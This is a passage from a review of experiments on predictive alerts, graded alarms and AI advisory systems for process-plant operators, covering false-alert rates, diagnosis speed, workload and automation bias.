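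Matching feels like a sensible compromise, but it gives worse results than a fixed rule when people can't tell true alerts from false ones. If 30 per cent of alerts are true and an operator acts on a random 30 per cent of them, the operator will be right 58 per cent of the time:

(0.3 × 0.3) + (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.58

If 70 per cent of alerts are false, an operator who ignores every alert will be right 70 per cent of the time. Ignoring them all makes sense only if missing an event is as bad as responding needlessly. If missing an event is far worse, acting on every alert can be the better choice even when most are false.

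Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond to alerts they can check. They ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Participants did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an automatic system inspected containers of finished product and showed a red light for any it classified as faulty. About six containers arrived each minute, and participants had five seconds to respond to each. The researchers called the red lights alarms, but the lights correspond to alerts because the system's classifications were uncertain.

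The inspection system always caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones, a sensitivity (d′) of 1.09. The researchers changed only how many containers were faulty, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of alerts were true, depending on the group. They told participants the real figures after a practice session.

In the first experiment, participants could not check the alerts. When 70 or 90 per cent of alerts were true, most people acted on nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than 90 per cent of the alerts, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three acted on almost every one.

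The later experiments let participants look at accurate data on a container before deciding, at the cost of time for their other work. The effect was clearest in the groups whose alerts were only 10 per cent true:

| Participants in experiment | Opportunity to check | Response when 10% of alerts were true |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | None | Acted on about 16% of alerts by the second half |
| 80 | A check took about 8 seconds | Checked most alerts; 98% of decisions were right |
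| 60 | A check took about 14 seconds | Still checked most alerts |
| 60 | Checks available, but with a third task to do | Ignored most alerts |

When participants could check the alerts and had a moderate workload, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Those with the least trustworthy alerts made more correct decisions than those whose alerts were 70 per cent true, who were right 82 per cent of the time and often acted without checking. The group with the least trustworthy alerts did check, but completed less of their other work than comparable participants in the first experiment.

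Manzey and colleagues also found that people were more willing to risk acting needlessly than to risk missing a fault, although the payments penalised both errors equally. Participants whose alerts were 90 per cent true often accepted a one-in-ten risk of acting needlessly. Those whose alerts were 10 per cent true rarely accepted the same risk of missing a fault, and checked instead.

Across 22 studies of people doing two or more tasks at once, Schuler found that for each rise of 10 percentage points in the share of alerts that were true, people acted without checking about 7 points more often and checked about 5 points less often. The two rates were equal when about 70 per cent of alerts were true. Only three of the studies supplied figures on checking, so the 70 per cent figure is tentative.

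### Air traffic controllers

Unlike students in a laboratory, air traffic controllers have a lot at stake and professional habits to draw on. They can also check an alert independently on their radar screens. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts issued at five facilities to warn controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47 per cent were false.

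False alerts did not seem to cause a cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers. Controllers at facilities with higher false-alert rates did not ignore more alerts or respond more slowly to true ones, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, which suggests they were watching the traffic and using the alert as a backup.

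The study is good evidence that false alerts don't always make professionals stop responding. But it compared existing facilities rather than assigning controllers to different rates of false alerts, so differences in traffic or training could have hidden an effect. Its alerts were also much more reliable than those in the hourly example, with more than half true compared with 9 per cent.

Some systems in use have far higher false-alert rates. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examines 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in a West African air traffic system, 313 of which experts judged false. Even good evidence from a system with a 47 per cent false-alert rate can't show how controllers, or plant operators, respond when nearly every alert is false.

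### What carries over to a plant

The findings on checking probably apply best to control rooms. A console operator can usually check an alert against other readings or with a colleague outside. If checks are quick and the shift is calm, a fairly high share of false alerts may be tolerable. During an upset, the operator has less time to check, and Manzey and colleagues' experiment with the third task suggests that operators would start ignoring alerts again.

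Checks in a plant are also less conclusive than those in the experiments, which always showed whether an alert was correct. When an operator finds nothing wrong after an early alert, the alert may be false, or there may be a fault that has no other signs yet. The earlier the alert, the harder it is to tell which. This is a particular problem for predictive models, which are valuable because they warn operators before the ordinary evidence is clear.

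Operators may also struggle to learn how trustworthy a model is. The students saw an alert every few seconds or minutes, so they could learn quickly. If five operators share the console in the hourly example equally, each will see about 19 alerts a year at the lower threshold, and fewer than two will be true. If true and false alerts arrive at random, there is more than a one-in-three chance that an operator's first ten alerts will all be false. That operator could reasonably conclude that the model doesn't work.

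When an operator responds to a true alert by correcting the process, the predicted alarm never sounds. The alert may then look false unless someone examines the data and works out what would have happened without the correction. A plant that counts every alert without a later alarm as false will therefore underrate a model that operators are using well.

Ignoring an alert is usually less dangerous than ignoring an alarm, because the operator loses lead time but keeps the ordinary protection. Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every warning when they cannot check it and a miss would be serious. They say chemical control rooms usually apply such a rule to alarms. Extending it to one model's alerts would require about 97 responses a year for nine real precursors, which is manageable if a response means a short check. Fifty such models would require more than 13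 responses a day.

### Graded alerts

An ordinary alert is either on or off. A graded alert, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, also shows how probable the trouble is, for example with amber for possible and red for likely. The model in the hourly example could use both its thresholds at once:

| Grade | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: above the higher threshold | 7 | About 9 | About 44% |
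| Amber: between the two thresholds | 2 | About 79 | About 2.5% |

The grades let the operator respond quickly to the 16 red alerts and look briefly at the 81 amber ones when time allows, but they don't make the model more sensitive. An operator who learns to ignore amber alerts will miss the same three precursors that the higher threshold alone would miss.

*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) reports signs of both the benefit and the danger. In the study, 60 university students controlled a water-and-heating process while watching for two faults, a steam line break and a ruptured steam generator tube. Some students had a two-state system whose "Alarm" was true half the time. Others had a three-state system whose "Alarm" was true 90 per cent of the time and whose "Warning" was true 10 per cent of the time.

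The researchers scored how well students responded to true signals and ignored false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the steam line break, students scored 0.92 with three states and 0.47 with two. After they opened the detailed indicators to diagnose the fault, the difference was much smaller, with scores of 0.97 with three states and 0.92 with two. This fits the finding that people can make up for poor alerts by checking.

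Students tended not to respond to "Warning", even though one in ten of these alerts was real. Some who skipped the indicators for the steam line break had more trouble telling whether the tube had ruptured, because a steam line break could make the readings for a tube rupture misleading. An improbable alert in a plant may also hold information that an operator needs for a later diagnosis. The students were not nuclear operators, and their simulator was much simpler than a real control room, so the size of the gain may differ in a plant.

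Other results on graded alerts are mixed. Schuler describes a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which four-level alerts helped only when the main task was difficult, though it had six participants. In a 2017 radar simulation, graded alerts changed how readily people reported a target but did not improve their ability to tell targets from other objects. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes a test of an aid that gave an estimate of certainty with each judgement. The aid had a d′ of 3, not far below that of the model in the hourly example. People still made poor use of it, and worked less efficiently with it than pairs of people worked with each other.

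Adding more alert levels may not help either. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) compared systems with two, three and four levels, and warned that users might simplify a four-level system by treating the two lowest warnings alike. Manzey and colleagues note that graded alerts have markedly improved decisions when people had no other information. Plant operators usually have other information, so quick access to the relevant trends may help as much as another alert level.

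The wording of the likelihood also matters. Schuler cites a study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 physicians had to work out how likely a disease was after a positive test. They reached the right answer in 10 per cent of cases when given probabilities and in 46 per cent when given counts of people. An alert may therefore be easier to judge when it comes with "about 9 of the last 97 were right" than when it comes with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alert rate of 1 per cent. Most operators would expect an alert with those rates to be right far more often than that.

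## Do earlier warnings lead to better diagnosis and action?

Even a correct alert that the operator believes may do little good. It could help the operator notice trouble sooner, settle on a cause sooner, settle on the right cause more often, or reduce damage and lost production. Noticing trouble sooner does not guarantee the other benefits. For example, an operator who gets ten minutes' notice of rising pressure in a distillation column can spend that time investigating the wrong cause.

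### Predicted alarms on a simulated depropanizer

The most direct test comes from Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*. Their system, Early Warning, predicts when alarms will sound and lists them on the alarm screen in advance. They asked 61 chemical engineering students to diagnose faults in a simulated depropanizer with and without these alerts. A depropanizer is a distillation column that separates propane and similar light hydrocarbons from heavier ones such as butane. The simulated one had 23 readings, eight of them with alarms.

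Each run contained one fault, such as a failing reflux pump or a loss of feed. The students saw the alarms arrive, opened the trends they wanted, and picked a cause from a list when they felt ready. They could not change anything in the plant. The right cause earned 1 point, a wrong cause in the same part of the column usually earned 0.5, and anything else earned nothing. Each student did three runs with alerts and three without, and the researchers discarded the first run of each set as practice, which left 122 runs of each kind. They also dropped six unusually slow answers from the timings.

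| Measure | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to a diagnosis | 124 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Median time to a diagnosis | 101 seconds | 126 seconds |
| Mean accuracy, all 61 students | 0.648 | 0.701 |
| Mean accuracy, 21 highest scorers | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Mean accuracy, 20 lowest scorers | 0.46 fell to 0.29 | 0.46 |

The students answered about 20 seconds sooner with alerts. The researchers report a p-value of 0.033, meaning that if the alerts had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in a hundred. The result is borderline, though. A simple two-sided comparison of the published means gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction of roughly zero to 40 seconds.

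Accuracy was slightly lower with alerts, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174). The same simple calculation gives a range from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.16 in accuracy, so the alerts probably did not make these students much more accurate and may have made them somewhat less so.

The timings also include wrong answers, so the 20 seconds measures how quickly students answered, whether or not they found the fault.

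### Why the students were faster but no more accurate

Over the four faults that counted, the system predicted 19 alarms an average of 28 seconds before they sounded. The first alert in each run came 12 to 31 seconds (18 on average) before the first alarm. A saving of about 20 seconds is roughly what one would expect if people did the same thinking but started earlier.

The students' mouse clicks fit that explanation. When the reflux pump was failing, the first alarm, for high temperature at the top of the column, sounded 24 seconds into the run. Its alert appeared at 10 seconds. Of the 31 students who had alerts, 17 opened the trend for that temperature, eight of them before the alarm. Of the 30 without alerts, 17 opened it, on average about nine seconds after the alarm. The students with alerts gave their diagnosis at 153 seconds, compared with 174 seconds for those without.

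Across all four faults, the students who used the advance notice opened the relevant trend an average of 14 seconds before the alarm. They used about 46 per cent of the time the alerts gave them. Many students didn't use the notice. In the reflux pump run, 23 of the 31 had not opened the temperature trend when the alarm sounded.

Adhitya and colleagues suggest that diagnostic accuracy didn't improve because the alerts contained the same information as the alarms. In the simulation, for example, losing the hot oil that heats the column sets off three alarms, and a fouled heater sets off the same three in the same order. Only the oil flow, which drops to zero when the oil is lost, distinguishes the two faults. Seeing the three alarms 25 seconds early doesn't help a student tell them apart if the student never looks at the oil flow.

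A poorly designed display is a less likely explanation, because *Evaluating the effectiveness of anticipatory alarms for proactive process monitoring* (Adhitya, Cheng and Lee, 2013) had already compared several ways of showing predicted alarms to users.

The fall in accuracy among the lowest scorers is the most worrying result. With alerts, these students opened 3.8 trends per run instead of 5.8, and a larger share of those were for readings in alarm. They may have focused on the predicted alarms and stopped looking elsewhere. If so, alerts could hinder the inexperienced operators who seem to need them most.

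But this group contained only 20 students, each of whom did two runs of each kind. The researchers formed the group after the experiment by ranking everyone's scores, and they report no significance test for the drop. This result is too weak to show that alerts harm trainees, but it is a reason to test alerts on them.

### A system that was never wrong

All 19 predicted alarms in the experiment went on to sound, and no alarm in those four faults sounded without a prediction, so the system had perfect recall and a positive predictive value of 100 per cent. Every run also contained a real fault, so the students had no reason to wonder whether an alert was false and lost no time on checks that found nothing. An operator using the hypothetical hourly model, with about nine false alerts in every ten, would have reason to doubt each alert and could lose time on such checks.

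The lead times were also far shorter than those companies report. The steam model at Port Arthur warned operators 10 to 18 minutes ahead, which is long enough to ask a colleague to check a pump. Such a check gives operators new evidence, whereas a 28-second warning only shows them the same evidence sooner. Longer lead times might therefore improve accuracy in a way this experiment could not detect. But the signs of a fault are usually fainter 15 minutes before an alarm than 28 seconds before it, so an early diagnosis may be harder to get right.

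No published experiment appears to have varied only the lead time of alerts for working operators. In *Experimental Evaluation of Predictive Information as an Operator Aid*, Lau, Bernard and colleagues (1988) tested predictive displays with operators of MIT's 5-megawatt research reactor and reported that the displays helped. But the operators were using them to control reactor power, which is a different task from finding an unknown fault.

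More recent work has addressed other questions. In *Taming entropy*, Naef (2023) began with a small pilot in which participants talked through a simulated fault while looking at maps of likely causes generated by a predictive method. After the pilot, she concluded that researchers first needed a more reliable way to judge operators' decisions, so her main study, with 35 participants, focused on that problem. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a study of 92 participants in a simulated formaldehyde plant, but its four groups differed in the kind of support they received, not in how early they received it.

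### Fewer alarms or fewer tasks

*How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021) describes an experiment in which Richard Simonson, of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, and colleagues tried to help operators without warning them any earlier. Eleven working console operators from a Canadian ethylene plant, with between a few months' and 30 years' experience, used a high-fidelity simulator of the section they normally ran.

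Each run began when the plant's propylene refrigeration compressor tripped. The operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves and stopping pumps, while excess gas burned in the flare. One valve stayed open when the operator tried to close it, although the screen showed it as shut. This was the reverse of the valve fault at Milford Haven. The operator had to discover the bad valve while still dealing with the compressor trip.

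The researchers varied the number of alarms and the amount of manual control between runs. The operator faced about 250 alarms in some runs and about five in others, where "smart" alarms took account of the state of the plant. The operator made about 120 control moves by hand in some runs and only about eight in others, where an automatic sequence called safe park made the rest.

| Change | Operators' rating of their workload | Material sent to the flare |
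|---|---|---|
| About 5 alarms instead of 250 | Substantially lower | About the same |
| About 8 moves instead of 120 | Lower | Lower |

Cutting the alarms made the upset feel easier to operators but didn't improve the result for the plant. Automating the routine moves made the upset feel easier and also improved the result. The researchers reported that response time, workload and flaring fell by 35 to 70 per cent overall.

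Their journal paper, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), has a fuller design, with three alarm arrangements and six scenarios. According to its abstract, alarm management and automation each had a significant effect on workload and performance. That seems to conflict with the flaring result in the magazine, but the statistical test combined workload and flaring, so a large fall in workload alone could have made the result significant.

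The flaring figure is the total flow to the flare from the first alarm until the operator identified the bad valve. A low total could mean that the operator found the valve sooner, that less gas went to the flare each minute, or both. The total was about the same with the smart alarms, so operators probably didn't find the valve much sooner with five alarms than with 250.

Two features of the experiment may have made the results look better than they should. The researchers told operators beforehand that the compressor would trip and that a valve would fail, but not which valve. The operators also knew safe park well because their plant had introduced it many years earlier, while the five-alarm arrangement was new to them.

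Simonson and colleagues' experiment suggests that operators in a major upset may lack time more than information. An alert gives them one more thing to look at, while an automatic sequence that makes a hundred routine moves frees them to work out why a reading doesn't make sense. The experiment did not test an alert that pointed to the bad valve, so it can't show which would have helped more.

### Noticing trouble without a model

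Operators can also spot a disturbance before the first alarm if their displays make it visible. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) describes a 2004 trial with 21 operators at a North American ethylene site. Ten used traditional screens, and 11 used displays designed by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, with trends of the important readings always in view. Neither group had a predictive model.

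In this study, earlier noticing went together with faster and more successful action. The operators with the new displays noticed the event before any alarm 48 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the others. They dealt with it in 10.6 minutes on average instead of 18.1, and succeeded 96 per cent of the time instead of 70.

The comparison is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The two groups came from different units, and each used a simulator of its own unit with familiar displays. Differences in the units or the training could explain some of the gap. The consortium was also assessing its own design. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) reprinted the figures more than 20 years after the trial.

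A test at a coal-fired power station in Nebraska had a better design in one respect, because the same eight operators used both the old and new displays. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Operator Human Machine Interface Case Study* (2009) reports that six of the eight noticed a stuck air damper with the new displays and three did with the old ones. Operators did better the second time they saw a scenario, so their first attempts are more informative. On the first attempt, all four operators using the new displays noticed the damper, and none of the four using the old ones did.

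Better detection made little difference to the outcome. Operators took the same average time to complete that scenario with both sets of displays. In the hardest scenario, a failed cooling-water pump forced operators to cut the station's output by half within minutes, and two operators lost the unit completely, one with each set. Operators also spotted a different stuck damper faster on the old screens, which they had used for years, than on the new ones, which they had had 90 minutes to learn.

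EPRI warns against drawing too many conclusions from eight people. PAS, the consultancy that wrote the report, had also published the handbook that the new displays were based on.

### Training and habit

Operators have the least time to read alerts during alarm floods, and a new display may not help much if they keep their old habits. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium tested three alarm displays with 45 console operators from Sasol's synthetic-fuel plants in South Africa. The simulated floods averaged 110 alarms in ten minutes, according to Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*. Earlier research, also reported by Chemical Processing, suggests that low-priority alarms begin to back up at about 30 in ten minutes, even when the operator has nothing else to do.

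The researchers taught the Sasol operators to pick out the part of the plant that needed attention and view only its alarms. Those who did so understood more of what was going wrong. Many went back to working through the whole list, as they did at their own consoles. Some believed they did better that way because they had noticed fewer alarms, but they did not know how many they were missing.

In *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display*, Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) tested 24 certified operators on a new display that laid out alarms on a timeline. When the operators filtered the alarms by area, they responded to more events and made fewer false responses than with the traditional list.

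Operators' opinions are a poor substitute for measurements of diagnosis and action. In the depropanizer experiment, 77 per cent of the students rated the predicted alarms as helpful, although their diagnoses were no more accurate. In a three-month pilot in a working control room at Sasol, most operators chose the new display when they could. This is good evidence that they would use it, but the pilot did not measure whether they handled upsets better.

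### From the simulator to a live shift

The finding most likely to carry over to plants is that a correct alert lets people start their diagnosis earlier, since this does not depend on the participants being students. However, a plant using a different model on a different unit should not expect to save 20 seconds, or any fixed share of the lead time.

An experienced operator might recognise a fault from the first alert and save much more time than a student, or might already have noticed the drifting reading and save none. The students also had only one column to watch. Adhitya and colleagues point out that an operator's area can be orders of magnitude larger and correspondingly more complex.

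In all these experiments, participants expected something to go wrong. On a live shift, an alert may arrive after weeks of steady running, while the operator is on the phone about a maintenance permit. One of the Nebraska operators said that the real plant had many more alarms than the simulator and that alarms there were much easier to miss. Noticing a problem earlier might therefore help more in a real control room than in a laboratory, provided the operator sees the alert.

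The evidence is most limited on plant outcomes. The students could not adjust the process, and the trials in which operators could adjust it tested displays, alarm reduction or automation instead of predictions. At Port Arthur, operators acted on at least two of the steam alerts, but nobody has published a comparison with similar pressure dips that came without a warning.

A simulator study could make this comparison. In *An experimental investigation of the effects of alarm processing and display*, six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators each completed 16 trials, covering eight alarm arrangements. A study with the same number of trials could test several lead times, with some false alerts mixed in, and record how quickly the crews named the fault and whether they kept the plant running safely.

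## What changes when the system also recommends an action?

An advisory system proposes a cause and a response, which an alert leaves the operator to work out. For example, it might report that a nitrogen valve has probably failed and recommend setting the flow by hand to 5.6 cubic metres an hour. The operator still makes the change, but must now judge the diagnosis and the instruction as well as the warning.

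Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and several partners built an advisory system for a simulated formaldehyde plant and tested it with people. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The plant turns methanol and air into about 10,000 kilograms of formaldehyde solution an hour. Much of the research concerns the plant's methanol tank, where nitrogen flows in to maintain the pressure as a pump draws methanol out. If the nitrogen stops, the pressure falls and the tank may eventually implode.

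### From a low flow to a recommendation

The system uses an influence diagram, a network that links causes, observations, actions and the value of their outcomes. Probabilities describe how each part of the network affects the next. The researchers derived many of these probabilities from physical equations, such as the gas law that relates the amount of nitrogen in the tank to its pressure.

The system starts by looking for observations that don't belong together. In automatic mode, nitrogen should flow at about 4 cubic metres an hour. If automatic mode is on and the flow is almost zero, something is wrong. The system compares how often the two observations would coincide by chance with how often the diagram expects them together:

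conflict = log [P(automatic) × P(low flow) ÷ P(both together)]

Suppose automatic mode is on 90 per cent of the time, the flow is low 5 per cent of the time, and both happen together 1 per cent of the time. The conflict is log((0.9 × 0.05) ÷ 0.01), or about 1.5 with natural logarithms. Any result above zero counts as a conflict.

The system then adds a possible fault to the calculation. If valve failures are present 1 per cent of the time and account for nine-tenths of the cases where the two observations coincide, the result becomes log(0.00045 ÷ 0.009), or about −3. The negative value means that a valve failure would explain the mismatch, so the system reports a valve failure.

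When the main nitrogen supply fails, the system at first attributes the problem to the control valve. It checks again after ten seconds, and if the conflict remains, it changes the diagnosis to a supply failure and recommends switching to the backup.

To choose an action, the system forecasts the plant's state minute by minute for the next ten minutes and looks for the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum of (value of each outcome × its probability given the evidence)

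For an invented example, suppose that losing the tank costs $1 million, roughly what Mietkiewicz and colleagues cite for a tank explosion:

| Action | Chance of losing the tank | Expected loss from the tank | Lost production | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the nitrogen on automatic | 20% | $200,000 | None | $200,000 |
| Set the nitrogen by hand | 1% | $10,000 | None | $10,000 |
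| Set the nitrogen by hand and slow the pump | 0.8% | $8,000 | $5,000 | $13,000 |

The system would recommend setting the nitrogen by hand. If engineers had left out the cost of lost production, it would also recommend slowing the pump. The advice therefore depends on costs that engineers chose, and operators can't see those costs from the recommendation alone.

The influence diagram works in ranges, so its recommendation might be a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. Another model picks an exact figure. It uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and learns from a score. In this case the score falls as readings move away from their targets:

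score = −(sum of the distances between the readings and their set points)

For the failed valve, this model proposed 5.6. If it had proposed 9, which is outside the range, the operator would have seen only the range. The check stops some extreme suggestions but does not protect against a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis determines both the range and which reinforcement-learning model runs.

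### One experiment, several papers

The group recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Their average age was 25. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, divided them into four groups with different support:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
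| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

After 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant, every participant faced the same three faults in the same order, in runs of 15 to 18 minutes:

- **Pressure control:** The automatic control of the tank's pressure fails, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- **Nitrogen supply:** The main supply fails. The operator switches to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slows the pump in the meantime so that the pressure falls less quickly.
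- **Temperature control:** A cooling-water control fails, and the operator can't repair it from the control room. The operator has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague deals with the fault on site.

Several papers report on these participants, so their results do not confirm one another independently. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) published the records of all 92 in *Experiment data*. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 people who had no recommendations with 25 who did. They call these groups 1 and 2, but the set-ups match groups 3 and 4 in the table. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same comparison in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. They give the total as 47, although their two groups also contain 23 and 25 people, which makes 48. *Managing the unexpected*, the study mentioned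 earlier of 92 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant, also appears to use this experiment.

Amazu and colleagues compared all four groups only on how helpful participants found the support. In the first scenario, people with white alarms rated the help they got in judging priorities at 2.8 out of 5 on average, while the other groups' averages were between 4.3 and 4.4. Adding recommendations made no reliable difference to how people rated their on-screen procedures. In the nitrogen-supply scenario, people with coloured alarms and paper procedures rated their procedures at 4.6, compared with 4.0 in the group that received recommendations.

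### Faster action

The participants who received advice acted sooner on average in every scenario. Mietkiewicz and colleagues timed both the first step in the procedure, such as switching a valve from automatic to manual, and the later corrective adjustment. They used data from 21 people in each group.

| Scenario | Step | Without advice | With advice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | First step | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | Below 0.01 |
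| | Correction | 339 seconds | 259 seconds | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply | First step | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | Below 0.01 |
| | Correction | 361 seconds | 155 seconds | Below 0.01 |
| Temperature control | First step | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | 0.14 |
| | Correction | 788 seconds | 680 seconds | 0.08 |

Only three of the six differences are statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The recommendations may not fully explain those three, because the system could also identify the cause of a fault before the alarm sounded. The experiment tested early warnings, diagnoses and recommendations together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

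The group also graded overall performance, but the grade mostly reflects speed. The quarter of participants who cleared the low-pressure alarm fastest were graded "optimal", the next quarter "good" and everyone else "poor". Advised participants got better grades in the pressure-control scenario. The difference was borderline in the nitrogen-supply scenario (p = 0.05), and they did no better in the last one (p = 1.00).

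A faster response helps a plant if it reduces damage or trips. Abbas and colleagues looked at whether each run ended in a safe recovery, air in the tank, a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor. The outcomes were nearly the same with and without advice.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using advice mainly when operators lack the time to work through ordinary procedures, but their own results only partly support this. Advice made the least reliable difference in the temperature-control scenario, which combined a difficult fault with many alarms. Abbas and colleagues found that advised participants followed the operating guidelines less accurately in this scenario and reported more workload. However, the scenario always came last, when participants may have been tired, and the researchers had modelled only part of the process for it.

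An earlier experiment on nuclear procedures had a clearer result. As Abbas and colleagues summarise it, Hsieh and colleagues asked 32 graduate students to identify the right procedure for an abnormal situation. With a decision support system, the students made 25 per cent fewer errors and took 25 per cent less time. However, choosing a procedure is a narrower task than bringing a plant back under control. The study also did not measure situation awareness.

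### Less frustration, but not clearly less work

After each run in Mietkiewicz and colleagues' study, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The overall score did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.59), and neither did scores on five of the six scales. The researchers nonetheless write in their abstract that the system can reduce cognitive workload.

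The exception was frustration, which was lower with advice (p = 0.04). But testing six scales gives a fair chance that at least one will cross the 0.05 threshold by luck. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and the frustration result does not meet the corrected threshold of about 0.008.

The researchers also point to heart rate, which was lower in the advised group. The difference was borderline on one statistical test (p = 0.05) and weaker on another (p = 0.09). The test compared 17 people who had advice with 14 who did not, and the analysis did not adjust for differences in their usual heart rates. Skin conductance, which tends to rise with stress, was if anything higher in the advised group. The experiment gives some evidence that advice makes an upset less frustrating, but little that it reduces the work.

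### Did participants understand the plant less well?

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. After each run, participants rated the situation and their own grasp of it on a questionnaire called SART. The groups did not differ reliably on any of its ten items. During the run, the researchers also asked three questions aloud, a method called SPAM, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The advised group scored lower overall on SPAM (p below 0.01), with reliably lower scores for monitoring and intervention but not for planning (p = 0.14).

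Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect over-reliance. They argue that people who work through a procedure take longer but understand the situation better. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the two groups answered different questions. In the list of questions published by Amazu and colleagues, unadvised participants had to say which of two alarms to verify first, and why, while the corresponding question for the advised group was what the decision support system was about.

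The timing of the questions also differed. According to their data paper, Amazu and colleagues usually asked them at about the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, but questioned the advised group right after particular actions. Someone who has just changed a valve setting may have had less time to think about its effects.

Both groups got the same final question, which asked what would change in the plant after their action and why. The advised group seems to have scored lower on it too, so differences in question wording can't explain the whole gap, although the timing might. This matters because an operator who doesn't know what an action should do will have trouble noticing when it hasn't worked.

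Abbas and colleagues report that advised participants who acknowledged more recommendations tended to have higher SPAM scores. This is weak evidence against the idea that following advice reduces understanding, because this group was also asked what the suggestion was about, so participants who paid attention to the advice would have scored well even if they understood little about the plant. The paper's abstract says that situation awareness increased, but its results section says that it was lower with advice, and the SPAM scores agree with the results section.

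### When the recommendation is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it against other evidence. An operator may carry out a wrong recommendation, or may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The danger is greater when the system is usually right, because operators then have little reason to keep checking.

The Turin and Dublin experiment can't show how often this happens, because Abbas and colleagues did not deliberately give anyone wrong advice. They treated the system's figures as the ideal response and measured participants' errors by how far their responses were from those figures. A participant who spotted a flaw in the advice and sensibly ignored it would therefore have been scored as making an error.

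Two of the scenarios included a wrong diagnosis or an ineffective recommendation. When the nitrogen supply failed, the system first identified the control valve as the cause, then the supply. In the temperature-control scenario, it first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand, which did not solve the problem. Neither scenario tested automation bias, because the system corrected its diagnosis of the nitrogen fault within seconds, and the planned response to the temperature fault began with the same ineffective adjustment for everyone.

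Many participants relied on the system less than its designers had hoped. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that many people in the advised group preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the recommendations only when they realised they were running out of time. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the recommendations. Several did not notice a new suggestion straight away, and some skipped crucial steps in the advice and failed to fix the fault.

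Participants did not always follow human advice either. In the temperature-control scenario, a supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but other alarms were also sounding and none of the participants concentrated on that one alone.

These observations suggest that people new to an advisory system may ignore good advice as readily as they accept bad advice. They are much weaker evidence about an operator who has seen the same system give correct advice for two years. Manzey and colleagues found that people often acted without checking when 70 per cent of their alerts were true, which is a better guide to that operator's behaviour. A fairly reliable advisory system might have the same effect. However, the experiment tested only warnings, and a recommendation to move a valve could have more serious consequences.

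### Can an explanation help the operator reject bad advice?

Suppose a flow meter sticks near zero while nitrogen is still flowing normally. A system that relies on the meter might attribute the reading to a failed valve and recommend raising the flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour. If the true flow is already 4, following the recommendation would push too much nitrogen into the tank.

An instruction without an explanation gives the operator little to question. The system could also explain that the flow is low, that the valve has probably failed and that the pressure should therefore be falling. If the operator checks the pressure trend and finds it steady, the flow meter is more likely to be at fault than the valve. An explanation is most useful here when it includes a claim the operator can check against a separate instrument.

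Explanations can also change how much operators trust advice without making them any better at judging it. Take an adviser that is right in 95 cases out of 100, and assume that rejecting right advice leads to a wrong action and rejecting wrong advice leads to a right one:

- An operator who follows every recommendation acts correctly 95 times.
- An operator who becomes more suspicious of everything might reject two of the five wrong recommendations but also ten of the right ones. That makes 87 correct actions.
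- An operator who can tell the two apart might reject four of the wrong recommendations and only two of the right ones. That makes 97.

The count gives all errors equal weight, though a plant might accept some needless rejections to avoid one disastrous instruction. Even so, the count shows why a change in trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation works. A useful test would include wrong recommendations and record whether operators rejected them more often than right ones.

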